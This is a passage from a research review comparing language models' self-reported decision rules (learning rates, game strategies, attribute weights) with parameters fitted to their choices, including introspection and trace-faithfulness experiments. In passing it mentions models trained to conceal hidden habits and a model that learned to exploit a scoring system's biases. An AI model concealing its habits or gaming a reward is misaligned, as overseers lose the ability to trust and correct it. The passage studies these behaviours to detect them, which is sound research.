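| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 7.0 |
| People | | 0.495 | 2.9 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 |

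The human values seem to come from an earlier experiment, so they are only a rough guide. Wins count as +1 and losses as −1 here, which doubles the gaps between values compared with the bandit. On the bandit's scale, the models' β values would be about 7 to 17, all above the limit of 5 in the earlier fit.

DeepSeek won 84 of 250 trials on the fixed schedule, while random choice would win 125. With the learning rates fitted to its choices on that schedule, the estimated value of a planet that loses 80% of the time would settle at about +0.6, although the planet's true average is −0.6. Under the formula, then, DeepSeek persisted because losses barely lowered the values it assigned to planets.

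The perseveration lengths are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's average is 27.4 trials on the random schedule, but no set of odds lasts more than 16, so the count must sometimes continue into later periods, when the old planet may be the better one again. On the random schedule, the odds can also go from favouring E to equal and back to favouring E. A player who then correctly chooses E is persevering by the paper's definition. This sequence of odds should occur in about a quarter of the periods included in the measure, and never on the fixed schedule. It may help explain why the random schedule increased perseveration in all three models while reducing the coins they lost through poor choices after a change.

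Wang and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula in which a result on one planet moves the other's value in the opposite direction:

Q_other ← Q_other + dα(−r − Q_other)

Here d sets the strength of this effect, from 0 to 1. On the fixed schedule, adding the new term changed Gemini-3's learning rates from almost equal to 0.37 for gains and 0.14 for losses, and lowered its β from 7.4 to 4.7. If Gemini-3 said that it learned equally from wins and losses, the statement would agree with one formula and conflict with the other. A trace might help to choose between them, since a model that updates both planets should sometimes write that a loss on E makes V look better.

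### What a high learning rate can mean

Wang and colleagues write that a high learning rate in a task with reversals may reflect a player noticing that the odds have changed. They warn against reading the human learning rates literally, which would mean that people ignored almost everything but the latest result.

Suppose a player knows that one planet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and is 90% sure that E is the better one. A loss on E is four times as likely if E is the worse planet. One loss lowers the odds that E is better from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and a second lowers them to 0.56:1, a probability of 36%. The player therefore stays after the first loss and switches after the second.

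A greedy Rescorla-Wagner learner that values E at 0.8 and V at 0.2 would behave in the same way, staying with E after one loss and switching to V after a second, only if 0.8(1 − α) is above 0.2 and 0.8(1 − α)² is below it. This requires an α between 0.5 and 0.75. The α must be this high because the learner switches only once E's value falls below V's value, which stays at 0.2. For a player who infers a change, the two losses also make V look better. Fitting the learner to that player's choices would therefore give a high α even though the player was not averaging rewards.

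People probably treat probabilistic reversal learning tasks as problems of inference rather than of learning values. *Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* notes that researchers have often described the tasks this way. In *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference*, an inference model accounted for human choices better than three Rescorla-Wagner models and a simple switching rule.

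A task with more than one thing to learn can distinguish between the two explanations. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, showed people and language models one of four nonsense words at a time, such as "baf", and asked for "left" or "right". From time to time, the correct answers to all four words reversed at once. After a reversal, a player that learns each word separately will get each one wrong until it has seen new feedback for that word, while a player that infers the reversal from one error will answer the next word correctly without new feedback on it.

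In some sessions, language models' accuracy jumped from close to zero on the first trial after a reversal to about 80% on the next, compared with over 90% for people. In others, it recovered slowly. The jump is this large partly because Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by accuracy on that same second trial. The frequency of these jumps is more informative. They were most common in people, less common in commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and least common in open-weight models, where they became more frequent with size.

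The same test would work on traces. A model that is averaging quickly should write only about the word or planet that just gave a bad result. If it has inferred a reversal, it should write that the answers have probably swapped and draw a conclusion about the other words or planets. Its next answer to a different word should also be correct. Mentioning a swap is weak evidence on its own if the model has already been told in the prompt that the odds may change, as in the planet game.

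If the task has only two planets, researchers could add a third that is known to win half the time. After the two losses on E in the example above, a player who inferred a change would expect V to win 58% of the time and would prefer it to the third planet. A player who only lowered E's value would still expect V to win 20% of the time and would choose the third planet.

Not all studies find low learning rates in language models. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared the choices of language models and people over 100 rounds with those of a player who relies on recent results. The models matched that player in 78% to 91% of decisions on average, considerably more often than people did. No model consistently followed win-stay, lose-shift or any other fixed rule. A model's statement that "I go by the latest result" could therefore be accurate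 in one task and wrong in another.

### Explaining a long run on one planet

A model could stay with one planet through many losses for at least five reasons. The table lists what a trace would probably contain in each case and which choices would confirm the explanation.

| Explanation | Likely content of the trace | Choices that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak learning from losses | Recent losses, dismissed as bad luck | More losses in a row hardly reduce staying, but a few wins on the other planet make the model switch |
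| Near-deterministic choice | A comparison of two estimates, with the higher one chosen however small the difference | The model stays until the estimates cross and then switches at once; the same history always gives the same choice |
| Repetition bonus | Consistency or "sticking with" a planet as a reason in itself | When two histories have the same results for each planet but a different last visit, the model follows the last visit |
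| Preference for the first-listed planet | Some other reason for the planet, with no mention of order | Swapping the names in the prompt swaps the choice |
| Averaging the whole history | Totals or averages over all trials | The model takes longer to respond to changes that come later in the game |

Order is probably the least important of these, although it explains why nearly every run of the two-armed bandit began on X, the planet named first. In 90% to 97% of runs with equal planets and the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time, but that planet was often Y. Gemini-2.5 chose X in only 61% of trials in this setting, so probably more than a third of its runs settled on Y. In the reversal study, Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the planets and changed their names, and found similar learning curves.

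Weak learning from losses is much harder to distinguish from a repetition bonus. A player that repeats choices regardless of the results will stay after losses as well as after wins, and a formula without ρ can fit this by lowering the learning rate for losses. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) showed in simulations that a formula with both separate learning rates and a repetition term can recover the true process. The reversal study had no repetition term, so DeepSeek's near-zero learning rate for losses could come from either weak learning or repetition.

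The start of a run can help show whether a model stays on a planet because it learns weakly from losses or because it has a repetition bonus. Before a planet has given any reward, weak learning from losses gives no reason to stay, because the planet's value has never risen, whereas a repetition bonus favors staying from the second trial. When each planet gives a reward a quarter of the time, a player who stays on one planet will get no reward in the first four visits in 32% of runs, so suitable cases should be common. Researchers would need to compare runs with the planet names in both orders, since a preference for the first-listed planet could also make a model stay.

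Averaging can look like a bias against losses too. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated an ideal learner for a two-armed bandit that shows the results of both arms. Its learning rate is the same for gains and losses but falls with each trial:

α = 1 / (t + 3)

where t is the number of results so far. The rate is 0.33 at the start and 0.05 after 17 results. When Godara fitted constant learning rates to this learner's choices, the rate for the chosen arm came out higher for gains than for losses. A falling rate and a bias towards gains both make a player switch less often, and the fit can represent only the bias. If a model wrote that it gave every past result equal weight, a higher fitted α for gains would therefore not refute it.

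Traces will be more useful for some of the five explanations than for others. A model is unlikely to mention a preference for the first-listed planet. It may write "bad luck" because the prompt in the reversal study includes a warning that even the better planet can lose. But a trace that cites totals for all 150 trials so far is fairly specific, and it implies that the next loss will have almost no effect.

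### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the learning rate a language model reports and the one fitted to its choices in the same runs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) perhaps comes closest. It fits a learning rate to choices in a gambling task and a sensitivity to punishment to choices in a card-sorting task, where models are also prompted to give a reason in each round. But it doesn't test those reasons against the fitted parameters.

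The comparison would not be difficult to make. Few models could give a meaningful answer to "what is your learning rate?", but researchers could ask for each planet's chance of winning before and after a result, in copies of the conversation. The stated learning rate would then be

α = (new estimate − old estimate) / (result − old estimate)

If a model put the chance of a win on E at 60%, saw a loss and lowered its estimate to 45%, its stated learning rate α would be 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. Repeating the calculation after wins and after losses would give a separate rate for each. If the estimate for V rose after the loss on E, the model would be doing more than averaging E's results.

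### Tit-for-tat, announced and estimated

Stated and estimated rules are both available for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 chatted with its human partners and often announced how it would play. The two most important rules are tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

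Anwar and Georgalos estimated the rules from the moves by strategy frequency estimation. This method starts from a list of candidate rules, in this case six. It assumes that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with a small probability γ. The probability of a player's moves under a given rule is then

(1 − γ)^(moves that fit the rule) × γ^(moves that break it)

Suppose γ is 0.03 and a partner defects only in round 2 of a five-round game. The player cooperates in every round except round 3. Tit-for-tat fits all five moves and gives them a probability of 0.86. Always cooperating fits four and gives a probability of 0.03. A player using grim trigger would have kept defecting in rounds 4 and 5, so that rule fits only three moves and gives a probability of 0.0008. The method combines these probabilities across players and finds the shares of the six rules that make the whole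 set of moves most likely.

But if both players cooperate in all five rounds, all three rules give a probability of 0.86, so the game doesn't help distinguish them.

| Chat | Tit-for-tat announced | Tit-for-tat estimated | Grim trigger announced | Grim trigger estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | | 8% |
| Before the game | 51% | 47% | 17% | 43% |
| Before every round | 51% | 64% | 2% | 0% |

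The announced figures are shares of GPT-5.2's conversations, and the estimated ones are shares of its play. Tit-for-tat was the most common specific rule in both. When GPT-5.2 could chat only before the game, it announced grim trigger more often, and the estimated share of grim trigger was also higher. In many other conversations, it said it would respond to defection but didn't say for how long. The true share of grim announcements is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the classifier missed six of the 18 in a test sample.

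This is some evidence of agreement, but only rounds that came after a defection could separate the rules, and these made up only about 16% of rounds in each chat condition, compared with 47% without chat. The most reliable estimate is therefore the 90% for tit-for-tat without chat, where GPT-5.2 announced nothing. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences between conditions to the moves that GPT-5.2 faced, and do not conclude that it changed its strategy. So the 43% for grim trigger may have little to do with what the model announced.

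The table also compares totals rather than individual games, so the totals could match even if GPT-5.2 had announced grim trigger in one set of games and played it in another. Anwar and Georgalos checked announced rules against the moves that followed, but most of those moves were cooperative whatever the announcement. In games with chat beforehand, a cooperative first move, which tit-for-tat requires, followed 96% of tit-for-tat announcements by either player, but cooperation also followed 94% of all messages.

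Moves after a defection are more informative. Anwar and Georgalos report that players carried out only half of their threats. This figure comes from 108 cases, in games with chat before every round, in which a player made a threat just after the partner had defected. They present it as a finding about their participants, but it combines both players, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 544 of the 558 messages that contained threats, so it is mainly about the model. It does not show that GPT-5.2 broke its word half the time, because a threat written after one defection may be about the next one. For example, "I'll cooperate now, but if you defect again, so will I" is consistent with cooperating in that round.

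These announcements were also messages to a partner, so GPT-5.2 had a reason to announce a rule that would encourage cooperation, whether or not the rule described its own play. The message was also part of its input when it chose, so the model may have followed the rule because it had announced it. Anwar and Georgalos treat stated and estimated rules as "distinct constructs". This is especially sensible for the human players, because tit-for-tat accounted for an estimated 40% of their play against other people, yet none of their messages stated it.

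### Rationales in the prisoner's dilemma

A rationale that no partner reads avoids some of these problems. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models write a rationale before every move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and two older ones, all now well behind the best. After each round, the game ended with a known probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament.

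Payne and Alloui-Cros summarised each model's play by how often it cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. These rates can be compared with those that well-known rules prescribe. All figures are percentages, and those for language models come from a tournament with a 10% chance of ending.

| Player | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
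|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only after a round in which the player defected and the partner cooperated. Gemini cooperated in 16% of those cases, so it played much more like grim trigger. If it described itself as a tit-for-tat player, the description would fit its choices after the other three outcomes but not after this one.

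The models' rationales often mentioned how long the game was likely to last, but the expected length did not always affect their moves. When the chance of the game ending was 75%, defection was nearly always the better choice, yet GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves, compared with 2% for Gemini in the same tournament. In one rationale, GPT-4o-mini cited the 75% chance and then argued that cooperating could build trust if the game continued. Mentioning a consideration in a rationale is therefore weak evidence of how much it influenced the choice.

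A mistake by Gemini is more informative. In the sample of rationales that Payne and Alloui-Cros coded from this tournament, Gemini cooperated only once after mentioning the game's length. In that rationale, it miscalculated the expected length as 4 rounds, which would be right if the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round. The chance was 75%, so the expected length was 1/0.75, or about 1.33 rounds. Gemini then argued that a game of several rounds made cooperation worthwhile, recommended tit-for-tat and cooperated.

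The move fits the mistaken figure well, since Gemini cooperated in 77% of its moves in the tournament where the expected length really was 4 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the slip as evidence that the reasoning shaped the decision, which is the most natural interpretation. But this is only one case, and a model that was already going to cooperate might have produced a wrong figure that supported its choice. Correcting the figure in the rationale and letting the model continue from there would help decide between these explanations.

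## Asking models for their decision weights when the true weights are known

When a language model's report differs from its fitted parameters, the fit may be wrong, because nobody knows the model's real decision rule. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow a known rule and then asking it to describe that rule. No published study seems to have done this with a learning rate, but several have done it with preferences, using a measure that psychologists also use on people.

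### Reported and fitted weights in people

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. Their answers correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 on average in the first study, and at 0.86 in a second study with new pairs of homes. The average correlation was 0.57 when people chose between real films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average for homes.

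About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues also ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to describe that participant's weights accurately. These observers reached correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants therefore knew something that the observers couldn't infer from the choices. This knowledge may have come from memories of earlier choices, although people with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate.

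People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. The fit distinguished six methods, such as deciding by a single attribute or giving every relevant attribute equal weight. Between 35% and 47% of participants reported the right method, compared with the 17% expected by chance. A learning rate also describes how a player combines information, so it may be harder to report than the importance of an attribute.

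### Training random weights into a model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, which means that they trained them further on new examples. The examples were choices by 100 characters, each of whom always chose the same kind of thing. Macbeth chose condos, for instance, and Thor chose refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character took the option with the higher score:

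score = sum of (weight × attribute value)

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, leaving aside the other three attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has a ceiling height of 0.9 and a floor area of 0.5, while condo B has 0.4 and 0.1. A scores 52 and B scores 28, so Macbeth takes A. The models were given 50 such choices for each character but not the weights.

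After the fine-tuning, each model made 50 new choices for each character, every one in its own conversation. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights behind these choices by logistic regression:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅)))

Here d₁ to d₅ are the differences between the two options on the five attributes, and w₁ to w₅ are the fitted weights. This is the softmax rule for two arms, with five differences instead of one. The correlation between the fitted and true weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

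In new conversations, the models then saw a pair of options and had to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without naming their choice. The reported weights, averaged over ten answers per character, correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The models couldn't have produced this result by guessing from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so a model could describe ordinary preferences fairly well by guessing, but Macbeth's weights are random, so he is just as likely to want low ones. Some common-sense preferences might still have survived the fine-tuning and affected both choices and reports. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the models the same questions before fine-tuning. Those reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

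The reports came from separate conversations, so the models also couldn't infer their weights from their past choices, as they can when researchers ask at the end of a bandit run. The instruction not to name a choice had the same purpose, since a model that had just written "A" could have given weights that made A look better.

But the correlations don't show that the models knew the size of each weight. Suppose a model knew only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and reported the same size every time. If it got every direction right, its reports would correlate with uniformly distributed weights at 0.87. To reach 0.54, it would need to get only about 81% of the directions right, if its mistakes were unrelated to the size of the weights. The reports may be quantitative, as Plunkett and colleagues say, but a correlation of 0.54 doesn't establish it.

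### What training in self-report added

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, fairly close to the 0.84 or 0.87 that a model would have scored by reporting the true weights exactly. The correct reports gave the true weights, not the slightly different ones the models had learned. If they had given the learned weights, the models might have scored well just by learning to report their deviations from the true weights, and these deviations probably leaned towards common sense.

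The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, based on their existing assumptions about each one. The correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the most useful of the three results, since researchers usually want to know about preferences they did not instill. It is also the least well controlled, because the weights were not randomly assigned, so common sense can shape both the choices and the reports. The training may have taught the models to express common-sense expectations more accurately on the scale from −100 to 100. Researchers could test this by asking a second model with the same training to guess the first model's weights.

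Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested how far such training carries over to other kinds of behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as always buying the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any version, to make each one describe its habit. The adapter also worked on versions it had not been trained with. AuditBench, a benchmark for detecting hidden habits, contains 56 versions trained not to admit theirs, and the adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of them.

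The adapter worked less well for habits that the model had from the start. The model described two habits in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after the adapter's training, but in 8% and 10% when they had been present throughout. Without the adapter, it never described the habits that had been present throughout. A language model's ordinary way of playing a bandit is also there from the start, so training in self-report may not reveal much of it.

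Another test model had learned 52 related habits for exploiting the biases of an automated scoring system. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them but never mentioned their common aim. A model could likewise correctly describe several of its habits in a bandit task without stating the rule that produces them.

### The stored-fact objection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit Plunkett and colleagues with the most careful controls in this field, but they don't accept those controls as proof of introspection. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which requires a report to depend on internal states and not just on cues in the input. The second, which they call second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own processing, rather than directly from that processing. A simple rule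 that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal signal was strong might be right every time, but it would fail the second condition because the signal would trigger the report directly.

Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment controls well for the first condition but argue that it leaves the second open. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have stored a fact, such as "Macbeth wants high ceilings", which the model could then report without monitoring its decision. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility. Singh and colleagues add that even the privileged access is limited, since anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights, as the experimenters did.

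Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the general problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention changes an internal state and also makes the model's report accurate, but the report does not depend on the state. Something similar happens in ordinary training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without examining its own architecture.

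There is some evidence that fine-tuning can have this effect. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to produce arbitrary words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 prompts. This also made the model better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training included no such questions. Naphade and colleagues see this as an explanation of how models learn to introspect. But the model may just have learned to associate each prompt with a word, and used that association both to answer the prompt and to predict its answer.

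In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training in self-report leads to causal bypass. Training a model to report values that the researchers had deliberately altered made its reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. Some of GPT-4o's improvement from 0.54 to 0.74 could therefore come from better guessing based on cues that correlate with the weights.

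The use of characters strengthens the objection. The models described what they would want as Macbeth, and learning what a fictional person wants from examples of his choices is ordinary learning. Researchers could ask "How much does Macbeth care about ceiling height?" without telling the model to imagine being him. If the answers were just as accurate, the models would not need special knowledge of themselves to give them.

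A stored fact might be a by-product of training that plays no part in the model's choices, in which case the report could stay the same while the choices changed. Or the model might use the fact when it chooses, in which case changing the fact would change both the report and the choices. Singh and colleagues would not count either case as introspection, but the second would be good enough for comparing reports with fitted parameters, because the report would describe something that drives the choices.

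### Whether choice and report share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this shared cause. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it also arises from the process it describes. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between reported and fitted weights. They repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen3 models, whose internals can be inspected, and did not train them to self-report.

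In Qwen3-32B, accurate reports came much later than accurate choices. After 1,000 training steps, its fitted weights correlated with the true ones at 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation had risen slightly to 0.92 and faithfulness had risen to 0.83. A model can therefore follow a rule quite consistently without being able to report it, so a poor report is not evidence that the fitted weights are wrong.

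The late jump did not occur in every model and setup. In Gemma 4 31B, faithfulness either rose along with the quality of the choices or stayed low. Smaller Qwen3 models came to choose about as well as the 32B model, but their reports did not become accurate. The 4B and 8B models tended to report the reverse of their preferences, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the period of poor reports early in training mostly disappeared.

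The difference seems to depend partly on where the preferences are stored in the series of layers through which a model processes text. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of fine-tuning from successive layers, the 3,000-step version of Qwen3-32B responded five or six layers earlier than the 1,000-step version. They also retrained Qwen3-14B, which had reported its weights badly after training on all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much better reports, while training only later layers did not. A plausible explanation is that a preference stored in a late layer can still affect the choice between A and B, but the layers that would put it into words come earlier and can't use it.

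They then tested more directly whether choices and reports use the same parts of the model. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. They added one adapter in each pair to the 1,000-step version and the other to the 3,000-step version. Both made good choices, but only the second gave faithful reports. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to choices and to reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones.

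An intervention supported this result. The researchers kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that all accurate reports come from a separate stored fact. The evidence applies to the faithful adapters as a group, but their similarities varied too much to judge any single one. An adapter with accurate reports and a low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through an unrelated process. The two groups also used different versions of the model, so something other than faithfulness could explain part of the gap. Within the 1,000-step version, similarity and faithfulness correlated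 at only 0.20 across 100 characters.

The result doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition either. If the model used a fact stored in an early layer both to choose and to report, the same overlap would appear without any monitoring.

### Predicting a choice

A model might also answer questions about its behaviour by working out what it would do. *Looking Inward* tested this by asking about properties of a model's short answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. After training on its own answers, Llama 70B predicted these properties correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama.

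The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. They did not train it further to predict its own behaviour, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%). This makes it less likely that the predictions relied on a fixed set of stored self-descriptions, though the additional training could have changed the behaviour and the predictions separately.

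*Looking Inward* proposes that the models simulate themselves, computing the answer internally and then reading the property from it. This would explain why they failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review. Singh and colleagues accept self-simulation as privileged access but not as second-order computation, because the model reads the property from an ordinary answer. Models also didn't always predict themselves better than another model did. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether the question "Are you sure?" would change its answer, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

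Newer models seem to have some of this ability without special training. In tests by Naphade and colleagues, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. GPT-5.2 could also estimate, without reasoning, how often it would pick each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning. These estimates were closer to its choices after reasoning than the choices it made without reasoning were.

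A bandit choice is a single letter or name, so a model could plausibly simulate where it would go after a loss on Planet X. To report its learning rate α, it would have to simulate its choices after at least two different histories and compare them, because α shows only in how the choice changes with the history. If it did this in writing, it would be inferring α from its own behaviour, which an observer could also do.

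### Why a learning rate is different

The preferences in these experiments are fixed, and each choice is independent of the others. For example, Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is the same in every conversation and applies to two condos described in the prompt. A learning rate, by contrast, describes change within a conversation.

The learning rate, α, is probably also harder to put into words. For attribute weights, a model only has to attach a number to a familiar phrase in the prompt, such as "ceiling height", whereas a bandit prompt doesn't mention a learning rate. A model can also get a respectable score for attribute weights by knowing only their signs, but α is always positive, so a useful report has to get its size right.

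The experiments don't test reports of β. The characters always took the option with the higher score, so there was no randomness to report. They also showed no perseveration, since no choice depended on the one before it.

When researchers ask a model about something that changes during a conversation, the question can alter what they are trying to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models' numerical ratings of emotional states and found that they mostly reflected the model's internal state after it had read the question, not the earlier state the researchers wanted to measure. A constant α should be less vulnerable to this. But if researchers calculate α from a model's estimates of a planet's value before and after a reward, asking for each estimate may change it.

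### A proposed experiment with simulated learners

The same method could be applied to learning rates as follows.

Researchers would first simulate the learners by creating perhaps 100 characters, drawing each one's α, β and ρ independently at random. Each character would play many two-armed bandits in its own setting. Thor, for example, might choose between two fishing lakes. Researchers should leave out very low values of β, because these make choices nearly random and α then hardly affects them.

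The second step would be to fine-tune the model on the choices. Each example would show a history of choices and rewards, followed by the character's next choice, but never the parameters. The model would learn to predict only the choices, not the rewards.

**3. Verify the parameters by fitting.** The fine-tuned model would choose for each character after new histories, and the researchers would fit α, β and ρ to those choices. It would be better to record the probability the model gives to each option, as Atkinson and colleagues did, than to always take its most likely answer, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The most likely choice is often the same at a β of 2 and a β of 10, so β would be hard to estimate from those answers alone.

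In this table, a win counts as 1, both values start at zero, ρ is zero, and the player has never visited lake Y.

| History | P(X) if α = 0.2 and β = 5 | P(X) if α = 0.8 and β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| X won once | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| X won twice | 0.86 | 0.77 |

After one win, the two learners choose X with the same probability, because only the product of α and β matters. After a second win, their probabilities differ. To identify ρ, researchers could add a history in which X won once and Y then lost once. Both lakes would have the same values as after the single win, but the last choice would be Y. For the first learner, a ρ of 0.1 would raise the probability of choosing X from 0.73 to 0.82 after the single win, and lower it from 0.73 to 0.62 after the loss at Y.

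Researchers could question the model in a new conversation, naming the character but giving no history. They could ask how far Thor's estimate for a lake would fall from 50% after one bad day, how often he would choose a slightly better lake, and how often he would go back to the same lake if both were equally good. They should also ask for a general description of how he learns, because a model might answer the concrete questions by simulating a choice.

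**5. Comparing the reports with the fitted values.** Each character has only one α, whereas the original experiment had five weights per character. With 100 characters, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63. That is precise enough to detect a real connection but not to rank models with similar scores.

Researchers could again question the original model, before fine-tuning, to see how much of the reports comes from general knowledge. They could also compare Thor's reported α with Macbeth's fitted one, where any correlation should disappear, and ask about Thor in the third person. A second model could estimate Thor's parameters from a sample of his choices, to test whether the reports contain more than an observer could infer.

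To test for causal bypassing, researchers could retrain Thor's α from 0.2 to 0.8 using only new choices, and ask for a report at regular intervals. If the choices changed long before the reports, as happened with Qwen3-32B, the two would not depend on α in the same way. If they changed together, the training might still have altered them separately, so researchers would also need to run the test for shared parts if the model had open weights.

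Finally, the researchers could train the model on correct reports for half of the characters and then ask how it learns when it plays as itself. They would compare its answer with two values of α, one fitted to its ordinary choices before any fine-tuning and one fitted to its choices afterwards, because training on 100 simulated learners could change how it plays.

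## Testing whether the reasoning trace determines the choice

A reasoning trace can match a choice without having influenced it. Suppose a model writes that it will try Planet Y because it has visited it only once, and then chooses Y. The written reasoning may have led to the choice, or the list of past trials may already have inclined the model towards Y, and that inclination may have produced both the reasoning and the choice. The fitted φ would be the same in both cases, because the fit uses only the history and the choices.

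A sum over all the traces that the model might write separates the two possibilities:

P(choice | history) = Σ P(trace | history) × P(choice | history, trace)

The fitted parameters summarise the left side of the equation. If the last term depends only on the trace, the history affects the choice only through what the model writes, so the parameters describe the written reasoning. If the last term depends only on the history, the trace doesn't affect the choice, and the parameters describe some other process. Ordinary runs can't distinguish these cases because each trace comes with the history that led to it, so researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

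### Cutting the trace short

The simplest test is to stop the trace after a few sentences, add a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and record the probability of each planet. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the choice develops. If the probability of Y stays near 0.5 until the model writes that it knows little about Y, and then jumps to 0.9, the written reasoning probably produced the choice. If the probability is 0.9 before the first word and stays there, the model could have made the same choice without the trace.

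Researchers could also fit the parameters to the choices the model is forced to make at each point where its trace is cut off. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's φ in the two-armed task from −0.22 to 2.55. If φ stayed low at early cuts and rose once the traces included a comparison of how often the model had played each machine, it would describe the written reasoning. A φ already near 2.55 with an empty trace would instead describe a process that doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

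In an early bandit study, *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) tracked the model's choice as its reasoning trace grew. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, wrote a short thought before pressing one of two buttons. After each token of the thought, they let the model finish its reply 20 times and counted how often it pressed the first button. They show two steps from one run. The count shifted as the thought developed in step 4, but the thought had no effect on the count in step 17.

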